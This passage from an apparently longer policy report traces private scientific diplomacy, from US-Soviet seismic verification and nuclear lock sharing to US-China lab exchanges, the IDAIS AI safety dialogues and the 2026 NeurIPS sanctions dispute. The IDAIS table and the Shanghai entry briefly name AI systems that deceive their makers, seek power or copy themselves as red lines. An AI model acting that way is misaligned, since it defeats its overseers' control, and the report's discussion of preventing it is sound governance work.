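where m is the magnitude of the waves, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b are numbers that they have to find from experience. The value of a depends on the rock. Hot rock beneath the Nevada test site absorbs more of the waves than the older, colder rock beneath the main Soviet site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. An American who applied Nevada's value to a Soviet test would therefore overestimate it. Suppose that b is 0.75 and that the right value of a for Semipalatinsk is 0.3 higher than Nevada's. The estimated yield will then be too large by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, and a lawful explosion of 150 kilotons will look like one of about 377. American officials did accuse the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, while many seismologists blamed the formula.

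The two sides could settle the matter by measuring closer to the explosions, but that required access. A private American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), obtained it on 28 May 1986, when it signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place three seismic stations around each country's main test site. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the group's own first-year costs at $2.4 million. NRDC wanted to show that verification was no obstacle to a complete test ban. The Reagan administration had refused a ban partly on the grounds that nobody could verify one, according to the newspaper report *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*. American universities supplied the seismologists. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987), a paper with American and Soviet authors,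 describes how a team set up the first station on 9 July 1986. The permanent stations were to have sensitive instruments in boreholes 300 feet deep, which NRDC expected to detect explosions of only a few tons at the Soviet site.

The Soviet state was closely involved in this private agreement. Six senior figures, including the foreign and defence ministers, sent a memorandum dated 25 June to the leadership of the Communist Party. The CPSU Central Committee's *On building seismic stations* (1986), dated the same day as the first station, committed the government to carrying out the scientists' agreement, put the Academy's vice-president, Yevgeny Velikhov, in charge and routed all foreign visitors through the Academy. It also told the propaganda department to promote the project in *Pravda* and on television. Soviet leaders were observing a moratorium on testing and had good reason to publicise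 it. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that they had not decided whether the Americans could keep recording once Soviet tests resumed. Thomas Cochran, the Council scientist who had conceived the project, suggested that the Soviet government might not want precise measurements of its explosions.

The American government was not a partner in the project, but it could still obstruct it. It refused visas for Soviet seismologists to visit the proposed stations in Nevada and California unless they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, a device for measuring large explosions. The administration was using the visas to press Moscow to accept better verification of the 1974 treaty. The Soviet side replied that seismologists were the wrong delegation for such a demonstration. NRDC expected to run the American stations without any Soviet visits, since the data could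 travel by microwave link. It also reported quiet help from people inside the executive branch, despite public criticism from a senior Pentagon official. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest tests for a year, and NRDC credited the project with contributing to that vote. Congress dropped the measure before it became law.

The project showed that Moscow would let Americans work with their own instruments beside its most important test site. It did not prove that a total ban was verifiable, because three stations around a known test site could not show whether the Soviet Union was able to hide a test elsewhere in its territory. Joseph Rotblat and Dorothy Hodgkin, both leaders of the older private channel, Pugwash, helped to organise a group of British seismologists whom the Council and the Academy invited to take part.

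In 1988 the two governments held an experiment of their own, the Joint Verification Experiment. On 17 August Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September Americans measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. The Americans used CORRTEX, a method in which engineers lower a long electrical cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom upwards, and electrical pulses track its remaining length. A larger explosion drives the shock wave faster, so the rate at which the cable shortens gives the yield. Each side also recorded the explosions with distant seismometers. With Y known from the cable and m from the seismometers, seismologists could solve the formula for a and use the corrected value for other tests at the same site. The governments signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the 1974 treaty came into force that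 December.

How much the private project contributed to this is open to dispute. Amramina and Pilipenko, in *Советско-американский проект* ("The Soviet-American project"), say that the stalled talks restarted because the scientific methods were demonstrated successfully and the allegations of Soviet violations were found to be mistaken. They conclude that scientists and private organisations can achieve what politicians cannot. That overstates the case, because only governments could set off the explosions of 1988 and let foreigners observe them up close, and the Reagan administration was already pressing for CORRTEX before the Council signed its agreement. Soviet policy on inspection was also changing for other reasons, and in 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev accepted inspectors under a treaty on medium-range missiles. The private project probably made it easier for Soviet officials to consider allowing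 access, but the agreement that followed was about verifying a limit, as Washington wanted, whereas the Council had set out to help end testing.

### Locks for a rival's warheads

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon. They protect against thieves, terrorists, and officers who might fire without orders. Bucknall and colleagues explain that Washington could share the designs because the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

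In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding builds a general explanation on this. A state may be willing to make a rival's weapons safer but unable to do so without giving away secrets. For a simple safety device, a general description is enough. A more complex device has to fit the weapon's design, so the helper needs to know something about the rival's weapon, and the rival learns something about how the helper builds its own. Some of the necessary knowledge is also tacit, which means people acquire it by working together and cannot get it from a document. Ding therefore expects states to share complex safety technology only when their scientists have been in contact long enough to know what they can discuss and whom they can trust.

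The Soviet case fits the first half of this, although it is not a pure example of sharing without contact, since American and Soviet scientists had been meeting at Pugwash conferences since 1957. The Russian case fits the second half, because American and Russian weapons laboratories dealt with each other directly from 1992. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, found that joint work in basic science opened the way to more sensitive subjects.

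The US refusal to help China is harder to explain. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recounts that his predecessor Harold Agnew visited the Chinese test site at Lop Nur in 1982, as a private citizen and the first Western visitor. His hosts asked for help with these locks. Agnew passed the request to Washington, where the Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought this very short-sighted. The legal reason was also weaker than it sounded. The treaty forbids giving anyone nuclear weapons or helping states without them to make them, but China had tested its first bomb in 1964 and counted as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty's definition.

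If the simplicity of the locks were enough to make sharing possible, Washington could have given China in 1982 what it had given Moscow 20 years earlier. Ding could reply that locks had become more complex by then and that American and Chinese weapons scientists hardly knew each other. The second point is fair for 1982, but by 1994 the scientists had been visiting each other for more than a decade, and Chinese scientists told Hecker they wanted to work on warhead safety and security. The State Department confined the cooperation to other subjects. Contact between scientists therefore depended partly on what the governments allowed, so a lack of contact can't fully explain why the governments withheld help. The United States let its laboratories get close to the Russians because it feared that a collapsing state would lose control of its weapons. That fear would have encouraged sharing regardless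 of what the scientists thought of each other.

Refusing may not have kept the technology from China either. By 1994 Hecker and his Los Alamos colleagues suspected that Russia had helped the Chinese with the locks.

### The American and Chinese weapons laboratories

Cooperation between the laboratories grew out of ordinary science. In 1978 the US National Academy of Sciences asked Los Alamos to receive a Chinese delegation interested in nuclear physics, fusion and lasers. Chinese physicists later spent long periods at the laboratory's particle accelerator. From 1984, the year China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Department of Energy supported training in measuring and tracking nuclear materials. The Chinese specialists who came for the training later formed the basis of China's own system for this work.

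Meanwhile Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University with little-known ties to the Chinese bomb programme, brought the programme's leading scientists to Los Alamos and invited Americans to China. The visits were never purely scientific. Three of the five Americans who went to Lop Nur in 1990 had links to foreign intelligence analysis, and Hecker writes that the Chinese knew that only the other two were full weapons scientists. The Department of Energy refused a Chinese request to see the Nevada Test Site in return.

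In 1994 Yang advised Hecker not to mix scientific and official roles when visiting the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons and is one of the country's most secret institutions. Hecker could deal with the academy's director if he came as a scientist, but would have to go through a military commission in Beijing if he came as an official. The director could approve foreign visits himself and needed permission from above only when foreign officials took part, so including an American official made a meeting harder to arrange.

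In July 1994 the State Department authorised a formal programme of exchanges with China. It limited the work to nonproliferation and protecting nuclear materials, and the programme also included civilian laboratories on both sides. Officials from six agencies, including the Pentagon and the National Security Council, joined a group that oversaw all of the laboratories' dealings with the Chinese. Many in Washington worried about espionage and about Chinese links to weapons programmes in Pakistan and North Korea. In Hecker's view, the Americans lost their close ties to the Chinese weapons scientists because of the oversight.

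The programme did produce useful work. It held five large workshops in its first two years, and joint projects began in 1997. In June 1998 scientists spent a week at a civilian institute in Beijing showing Chinese officials how a single system could combine technologies for guarding nuclear materials and accounting for them.

The exchanges ended within a year. A House committee chaired by Christopher Cox had been investigating transfers of missile and space technology to China. In October 1998 it widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories, because an informant had shown the CIA in 1995 that China had details of several American warheads. The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced of these warheads. In March 1999 the *New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had dismissed a scientist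 there, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

An official panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage. It found that China had obtained classified information by espionage and that this had probably sped up parts of its weapons work. China had more likely used the information to inform its own designs than to copy American warheads. The panel also asked for a separate assessment of the contacts between laboratories, noting that these contacts could be valuable for safety and nonproliferation. Hecker says Congress and the government ignored this advice. American agencies discouraged further contact, and the Chinese government cut its ties with the Department of Energy's laboratories.

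Hecker is not a neutral witness, because he ran Los Alamos for most of the period under suspicion. He maintains that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage there, but he describes another kind of leakage. He believes that the Chinese visitors cared less about particular weapons than about how Americans organised research, and that China later rebuilt its weapons laboratories along American lines. Rules on classified information do little to stop visitors from learning how research is organised. Hecker sees the rebuilding mainly as evidence of Chinese ability, but an American official could reasonably conclude that the visits helped a rival. Hecker also believes that the cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, though he admits that the Americans don't know how much the military sites adopted, because they lost contact with them.

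The political damage outlasted several changes of government. In 2004 Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese weapons academy, told Hecker that he favoured resuming the exchanges. His superiors wanted a letter from the Department of Energy stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. American officials were willing to call it "legal" but not "beneficial", and neither the Bush nor the Obama administration ever sent the letter. The accusations had also humiliated the Chinese scientists, whose own relatives thought their achievements were stolen. Meanwhile, Chinese weapons scientists had been working with Russian weapons institutes since the early 1990s, and in 2020 the head of the Chinese academy wrote to the Russians about their continuing cooperation.

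Official cooperation with China's civilian nuclear institutes recovered. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories helped to improve the protection of 11 facilities that held large amounts of radioactive material, and in 2016 a nuclear security training centre that the two governments had planned together opened near Beijing. Access to the weapons scientists resumed privately. Hecker moved to Stanford University, where two American foundations paid for workshops with some of the same Chinese experts. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) includes protection against nuclear and radiological terrorism in the work of 2014 to 2020. But the Chinese state still decided who could travel, and after 2013 it severely restricted foreign trips by the Chinese participants, so most of the meetings had to take place in China. Unofficial talks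 on nuclear security continue, and NTI held some at the training centre in July 2026, when official engagement had stalled (NTI, 2026).

### Where AI is different

Governments owned the warheads and employed or funded their designers, so a Soviet government that liked the American lock could order its engineers to fit one. Private companies build most of the leading AI systems, so two governments that agree on a safety measure still have to get their companies to use it. A company may also refuse to share a method that its government would willingly give away, because it has commercial secrets to protect from domestic competitors.

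Nuclear explosions are also very hard to conceal. A large underground test shakes seismometers thousands of kilometres away, whether or not the testing country cooperates, and the remaining disputes in the 1980s were about small explosions and exact yields. Training a dangerous AI model produces no such signal, and the computers used may look much like those running an ordinary online service, so AI verification researchers have to start with less than seismologists had in 1958. It is also less clear what to measure. The 1974 treaty limited a single number that both sides knew how to define, whereas a model's danger depends on what people ask it to do and what tools they give it.

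The locks were a separable part of the weapon, so knowing how to keep a warhead from going off without a code does not help anyone build a bigger one. Many techniques for controlling AI models, by contrast, also make the models more useful. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the history of the locks to argue that contact between experts now could make cooperation possible later. But it suggests that for now it may be safer to discuss procedures for managing risk or reporting incidents than technical subjects, which might help China build stronger AI. That advice is hard to reconcile with Ding's argument, since scientists who never discuss technical work will not build the familiarity that he thinks they need to share complex technology. AI scientists also have less time to build it, because developers replace their leading models within months,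 whereas the American and Chinese weapons laboratories took 16 years to get from a first visit to a formal programme.

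## Dialogues run without government sponsorship

AI researchers from rival countries were meeting privately before their governments held regular talks on AI. On 31 October 2023, the day before Britain opened its first AI Safety Summit, scientists from China, the United States, Canada, Britain and elsewhere in Europe met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, convened the meeting. It became the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), of which there had been five by April 2026. No ministry is listed as a host of any of them, so the series is a fair test of what experts can achieve by themselves.

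### Five meetings and what they asked for

The Safe AI Forum, which began as a project of the research non-profit FAR.AI, organises the dialogues with various partners. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* describes the first four meetings, and Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes the fifth.

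| Date and place | Convenors or hosts | Subject | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2023, Ditchley Park | The four founding scientists | Risks from the most advanced AI | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| 10–11 March 2024, Beijing | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Red lines for AI development | No systems that copy or improve themselves, seek power, deceive their makers, or help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks |
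| 5–8 September 2024, Venice | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | How to enforce the red lines | Emergency agreements, assurances of safety before release, research on verification |
| 22–25 July 2025, Shanghai | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception by AI systems | Compulsory testing and monitoring, red lines that others can verify, systems designed to be safe from the start |
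| 17–19 April 2026, London | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyberattacks and biological attacks using AI | Joint prevention by states, with tests before release and controls on access |

The 19 people who signed at Ditchley Park agreed on little more than a general direction. The statement signed in Beijing was more specific, and its 24 signatories included the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, both Chinese developers. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* presents the red lines as a way for countries to coordinate and includes a commitment to add to them at later meetings.

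In Venice the scientists proposed ways for states to enforce such limits. According to IT-Online's *Scientists call for global AI action to avert catastrophe* (2024), they wanted national AI safety authorities to register models, collect incident reports and agree on tripwires, warning signs that set off a planned response. Before releasing a model that passed a certain level of capability, a developer would have to present a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe. Independent auditors would check the developer's assurances, and monitoring would continue after release. In a newsletter article, Meaghan Tobin adds that an international body would coordinate the national authorities. The scientists also wanted countries to be able to discuss risks without making companies share proprietary information with competitors.

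The London statement is the most urgent of the five. Its signatories predict that within a year, groups or individuals with minimal resources will be able to carry out some cyberattacks that previously only states could. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the full text. The signatories ask governments and developers to set levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and, where necessary, a delayed release. They want a legal compact on these measures because they don't think voluntary promises are enough. They also want compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders. They give the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination, but ask leading AI countries to develop their own capacity to test models, so countries would do much of the work in parallel.

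In Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, the scientists agreed on a statement before presenting it to people with power. In the two Chinese cities, these were senior officials and company executives, and IDAIS reports that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm". Agreeing on the text first kept the officials from bargaining over it in the room, although some participants will have known what their governments could accept.

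IDAIS names its hosts and partners in these accounts but not its donors. The Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice meeting, is a private body, whereas BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory both have state backing. If either contributed money or staff, the meeting had some public support even though no ministry was involved. The scientists don't seem to regard public money as a problem in itself. In Venice they asked for a wide range of governments and philanthropists to fund verification research, to keep it independent. Almost everything else they have asked for since 2023 would also require governments to act.

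### How to run a private dialogue

On the day of the Ditchley Park meeting, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published advice by Guest and two colleagues for people organising such dialogues. One of the colleagues, Fynn Heide, now runs the Safe AI Forum. The three drew on handbooks on track 2 diplomacy, their own experience, and past meetings where people from countries on bad terms had tried to reduce the risks of a powerful technology. They admit they had little experience of AI safety dialogues.

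Guest and colleagues did not search systematically for cases, and they settled on three. The Pugwash conferences were the closest match. The second was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists drew up safety guidelines for combining DNA from different sources. The US National Institutes of Health adopted its recommendations, but only 12 of its 139 participants came from countries that were not American allies, and half of those worked in Switzerland. The third, a series of AI ethics workshops held since 2019 with participants from Eastern and Western countries, does not concentrate on catastrophic risks. The handbooks deal mainly with violent conflicts. Guest and colleagues therefore could not compare AI dialogues that followed their advice with others that ignored it, and they tell organisers to depart from it where its reasoning doesn't apply.

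Much of the advice aims to keep each side from thinking that the other controls the meeting. Guest and colleagues recommend "non-partisan" funding, which mainly means foundations without strong links to a political party or to a hawkish or dovish policy towards the countries attending. Private funding can also be partisan, as it was when Cyrus Eaton paid for Pugwash. They also recommend neutral ground, such as Singapore or Switzerland, and participants from third countries, who make it harder to treat the meeting as a contest between Americans and Chinese. But few third countries are suitable. Of the ten countries that produce the most AI research, all except the United States, China and India are clearly American allies.

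Guest and colleagues suggest using the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Organisers might also withhold some names from the public, to protect people who would take a political risk by attending. Guest and colleagues don't think organisers could hide the names from governments, or that they should try.

IDAIS has only partly followed this advice. It brings in people from third countries such as Canada and Singapore, but it publishes the signatories' names and has never met in Singapore or Switzerland. Guest and colleagues recognise that publishing names has an advantage, since a joint statement shows each country that experts in the other are worried too. Without that knowledge, developers on both sides may neglect safety because they assume their rivals will.

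### Harms that need no government

Guest and colleagues also describe three ways a dialogue could do harm. Arguing that AI could cause a catastrophe implies that it could be extremely powerful, and some listeners may conclude that their own country should build it first. Researchers who discuss safety in detail may pass on know-how for building more capable systems. Participants may lose standing at home for meeting people from a rival country, which would leave those who care about safety with less influence.

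Conversation itself can raise interest in powerful AI and leak know-how, so keeping governments out does not prevent either harm. Participants' reputations can also suffer, depending on how officials and the public see contact with a rival, and this risk may be greater for a private meeting than for an official one. Guest and colleagues warn that officials could see a private dialogue as an unauthorised attempt to make foreign policy. A government that had approved the meeting would have little basis for that complaint, although its political opponents might still attack the participants.

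They consider the danger of leaks small, since a researcher who wants to share a discovery can publish it. As a precaution, they suggest vetting participants, banning technical details that could speed up AI development and keeping to conceptual questions. They also advise putting technical problems on the agenda, because such problems often have clearer right answers than political ones and working on them builds trust. This advice is in tension with the limits on technical discussion. IDAIS has partly avoided this tension by writing about what AI systems must not do and who should check, which reveals little about how to build them.

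### Participants with ties to the state

A dialogue with no official delegation may still include many people whose employers depend on a government. Thirteen of the 24 signatories in Beijing came from Chinese institutions or had held office in China. Eight of the 13 had posts at public universities or state-backed research institutes, including three leaders of BAAI. Four were from private companies, and one was Fu Ying, the former vice minister of foreign affairs. Two people from CAICT, the think tank under China's industry ministry, signed the Shanghai statement.

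Officials from other governments attended too. The head of Singapore's AI safety institute signed the statements in both Beijing and Venice, and a senior official from the country's media and communications regulator also signed in Venice. If track 2 means no government participants, the Venice meeting was closer to track 1.5.

Guest and colleagues expect the problem to be greater on the Chinese side, because Beijing has more political influence over universities and companies than Washington does and is more involved in developing advanced AI. According to China Focus, a University of California San Diego publication, Western researchers have to ask whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent analysis or a message from the state, and the answer affects which projects they are willing to take on. But the same ties to the state give Chinese researchers more direct influence on policy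 at home.

This makes it hard to apply a rule that governments should stay out. Excluding everyone from a state-funded body would have kept most of the Chinese signatories out of the Beijing meeting, along with many Western academics who rely on public grants. A narrower rule against people who speak officially for a government would have allowed the meeting, but would not remove the limits on what participants may say. State ties can also be useful. IDAIS probably owed some of its access to senior officials in Beijing and Shanghai to well-connected partners and signatories, and wholly independent researchers might not have had the same access.

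### The case for research without political sponsors

In a 2026 essay for China Focus, Yaqi Li, a recent graduate in international relations, argues that private dialogues can outlast diplomacy. Li separates cooperation on policy, such as shared regulations and standards, from cooperation on research, which produces technical knowledge and a common vocabulary. Under the second Trump administration, Li writes, cooperation on policy collapsed while cooperation on research intensified. Li's explanation is that researchers don't need a diplomatic agreement, government budget or political sponsor. Foundations can fund their work, universities can host it, and the findings remain useful when relations are bad.

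The best evidence for this is a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which began in October 2019 with money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. It held 12 rounds, with delegations of nearly 40 experts, through a pandemic, a trade war, a crisis over Taiwan and two changes of American president. In August 2024 it published a glossary of AI terms with American and Chinese definitions side by side, which it updated in January 2026. Officials can use the glossary to avoid misunderstanding each other, even if their governments agree on nothing.

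Li contrasts this with cooperation on climate change, which depended on sponsorship from national leaders, including joint declarations by Presidents Obama and Xi, and shrank when Trump withdrew American support in his first term. But this compares official climate diplomacy with unofficial AI research, and Li also describes official cooperation on AI breaking down. A fairer comparison would be whether climate scientists, like AI researchers, kept working together after official cooperation declined. Official cooperation can also recover. After Trump left office in 2021, the American and Chinese climate envoys, John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua, negotiated new joint statements.

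Li also attributes the durability of research to personal networks. People who once worked at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI have moved to the British government's AI safety institute, Google DeepMind and Concordia AI in Beijing, so if one dialogue closed they would still have other ways to stay in touch. But they would still need permission to travel. After 2013 China restricted foreign trips by the nuclear experts who attended Hecker's privately funded workshops, and sanctions can stop people from working together even when they don't have to travel. The AI dialogues have continued through years in which the two governments were not cooperating, but neither government has yet made a serious attempt to stop them.

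### Who acts on the findings

Li accepts that this research seldom reaches policymakers. The glossary, for example, has no route into the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's standards agency. In Washington, the people who attend private dialogues mostly belong to different professional circles from those who brief Congress on AI strategy. Li proposes appointing people to link the dialogues with standards bodies in both countries, hiring more dialogue participants into government, and giving policymakers regular briefings. Researchers may be able to produce findings without a political sponsor, but all three proposals for getting those findings used depend on officials being willing to take part.

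The record of IDAIS supports the same conclusion. Its organisers' account of the first four meetings mentions no law, budget or company policy that followed from their statements, though they would have every reason to advertise one. The evidence of influence is circumstantial. Yao and Fu Ying, who both signed in Venice, later became leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association. The association's founding document calls for early-warning thresholds, which had been on the agenda in Venice a few months earlier. That may be a sign of influence, but the association lacked the means to set such thresholds.

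MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, quotes President Xi as calling for better measures to "forestall loss of control". IDAIS scientists had been warning Chinese officials about that danger since 2024, but so had others, and nothing in the speech connects it to the IDAIS statements. Guest and colleagues expected most of a dialogue's influence to come from private conversations between participants and their own institutions, which would leave few traces. The lack of public evidence therefore does little to rule out an effect from IDAIS, but it doesn't support one either.

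Some requests have clearly gone unanswered. In Venice and Shanghai, the scientists asked for an international body to coordinate safety measures. In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and his fellow IDAIS signatory Geoffrey Hinton, were still asking for one, this time to oversee how developers contain AI systems capable of cyberattacks. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said a few days earlier that the EU's existing AI law was enough to deal with rogue AI systems.

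A 2026 article from Tsinghua CISS, the centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings, argues that experts at IDAIS and in track 2 talks have already discussed many of the technical questions about preventing misuse of AI. It argues that the remaining obstacle is mainly political and that governments should avoid new sanctions before official talks. This is a Chinese view of who is to blame, since China has long complained about American sanctions and technology controls. But if the technical questions are as well understood as the article suggests, another private meeting on the same subjects would add little unless officials were ready to use the results.

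Some experts take their findings to politicians directly. On 30 April 2026, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, both IDAIS signatories, spoke about existential risks from AI at a public meeting on Capitol Hill chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). They gained the attention of one senator, who cannot pass a law or open negotiations with China by himself.

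Three American policy researchers made a similar effort in China. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes their six-day visit to Shanghai and Beijing, which began on 22 April. They travelled as private experts, although Steven Kelly had served twice on the staff of the National Security Council and Mark Beall had directed AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. They spoke at forums at Fudan University and in Beijing about the danger of losing control of AI. Kelly presented a way of spotting early warning signs, adapted from intelligence agencies' methods, and Karson Elmgren explained how developers could use monitoring and other AI systems to supervise models too complex for people to check unaided.

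They also met privately with researchers, company representatives and officials, and count these meetings among the most substantive conversations of the trip. They came home convinced that the two countries had a basis for a structured dialogue, and they describe their visit as groundwork for one. Two weeks later Trump and Xi agreed to restart official talks on AI. The visit may have helped, but the visitors say the press had already reported during their trip that AI would be on the presidents' agenda.

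## Sanctions, visas and the 2026 NeurIPS dispute

The organisers of a private conference must obey the law of the country where they are registered. In March 2026 this caused a dispute at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest and most influential AI research conferences, when American sanctions law set off a Chinese boycott. No government helped organise the conference, which is run by a non-profit foundation in California and relies on volunteer reviewers from around the world. It is not a safety conference, but people who work on AI safety publish there alongside the rest of the field.

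### Four days in March

On 23 March the foundation published a handbook for authors submitting papers to its 2026 conference, due in Sydney that December. According to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), NeurIPS had never before explicitly tied submissions to compliance with US sanctions. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an analysis on the blog yage.ai, reproduces the original wording. The organisers wrote that US law forbade them to provide "services" to people representing sanctioned institutions. They counted peer review, editing and publishing as services, so they could not accept these people's papers. To identify the institutions, they linked to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that administers sanctions.

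The tool covers several lists, which together include much of China's technology industry. A Reuters report in The Standard, *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities*, named the chipmaker SMIC and the telecommunications company Huawei, a past sponsor of the conference. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) also named the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk, and took the rule to cover their collaborators too. On that reading, a university researcher with a co-author at Huawei could not have submitted their joint paper.

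The China Computer Federation, a professional society, responded on 25 March by asking Chinese researchers not to submit or review papers for NeurIPS and threatening to remove the conference from its recommended list. The Chinese Association of Automation called for its own boycott the next day, according to *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Some researchers outside China also objected. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no link to a listed institution, announced on 26 March that she would not review for the conference that year.

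On 27 March the organisers apologised. NeurIPS (2026) explained that the linked tool covered a much broader set of restrictions than the foundation had to follow. The organisers blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers and denied that anyone had meant to go beyond the law.

It is hard to tell how much the Chinese boycott contributed to this, because several pressures arrived within the same few days. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* argues that China had leverage because its researchers supply so many of the papers and reviews, but also credits criticism from elsewhere and the foundation's concern for its reputation. The organisers had posted a vaguer response on 26 March, so they were already reconsidering before the largest Chinese science body announced its penalties on the 27th.

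### What the law required

Two of the lists in the search tool have very different legal effects. Americans may not do any business with people and organisations on the list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), whose US assets are frozen. The list of companies linked to the Chinese military only stops Americans from trading those companies' publicly listed securities. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* places Huawei and SMIC on this military list. If that is right, the sanctions stopped Americans from buying SMIC's shares but not from reviewing a paper by one of its engineers, so for four days the conference was stricter with these companies than the US Treasury was.

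The corrected rule in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* excludes SDNs and anyone the organisers "reasonably" believe to represent or be affiliated with one. It accepts papers from institutions that appear only on other lists. Some Chinese organisations remain excluded. Global Times puts the number of Chinese entities under SDN sanctions at 873, though it is unclear how many do AI research. The organisers also have to decide for themselves what counts as an affiliation. The corrected page still wrongly places the sanctions office in the State Department.

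The law on reviewing an SDN's paper may be less clear than the organisers' description of it as "strictly prohibited" suggests. No court has decided whether peer review is a service under the sanctions rules, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*. The blog cites a 2024 settlement in which OFAC accepted that, under narrow conditions, letting a sanctioned person speak at a public conference is not a prohibited service. Reviewing goes further than providing a platform, because reviewers suggest changes and authors revise in response. American law also exempts information from sanctions, but the exemption covers finished works, and a paper under review is unfinished.

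An earlier case gives researchers some reason to expect leniency. OFAC once ruled that journals needed government permission to edit papers from countries under a trade embargo. According to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*, it reversed this in 2004, and journals of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) could continue reviewing and copyediting papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan. But that decision concerned authors in embargoed countries, so it does not settle what a conference may do for an organisation that the US government has listed by name.

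In 2019 the IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers, and the China Computer Federation reacted much as it did in 2026. The Commerce Department ended that dispute by clarifying that peer review did not fall under its export controls, which have an exception for fundamental research. OFAC had issued no such clarification about NeurIPS when the blog's analysis appeared, shortly after the apology. The conference's corrected rule therefore depends on how the foundation's lawyers interpret the law, and they could change their minds if enforcement became stricter. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the organisers could have used the handbook to tell authors whether they had asked OFAC for an exemption.

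Lawyers in this position have good reason to be too strict. A foundation that reviews a forbidden paper may face a penalty, while one that wrongly rejects a lawful paper usually only annoys the author. Excessive caution mainly harms the people it keeps out. At NeurIPS they were numerous and organised enough to make the foundation suffer some of the consequences, but a smaller group at a less prominent conference might not have been. A government can reduce this caution with little effort by explaining what it does not prohibit, as American officials did in 2004 and 2019.

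### A boycott that outlasted the rule

The original wording is unlikely to have kept out any papers, because the organisers withdrew it on 27 March and NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) set the deadline for full papers at 6 May. But on the day of the apology, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation for science and technology professionals, announced penalties and then kept them in place. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) reports that CAST accused the conference of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange.

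The penalties imposed by the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) were narrower than some of the coverage suggested. Its *Statement* (2026) contains two measures. CAST would stop paying for scholars to attend NeurIPS 2026 and would spend the money on domestic conferences, or on international ones that respected Chinese scholars' rights. Researchers applying for projects that CAST itself funds could also no longer list a NeurIPS 2026 paper among their representative achievements. CAST would still recognise the influence of such a paper if one of China's national academic societies had evaluated it fairly. The Wire China reported more broadly that CAST would not count NeurIPS 2026 papers as academic achievements when assessing scientists' work.

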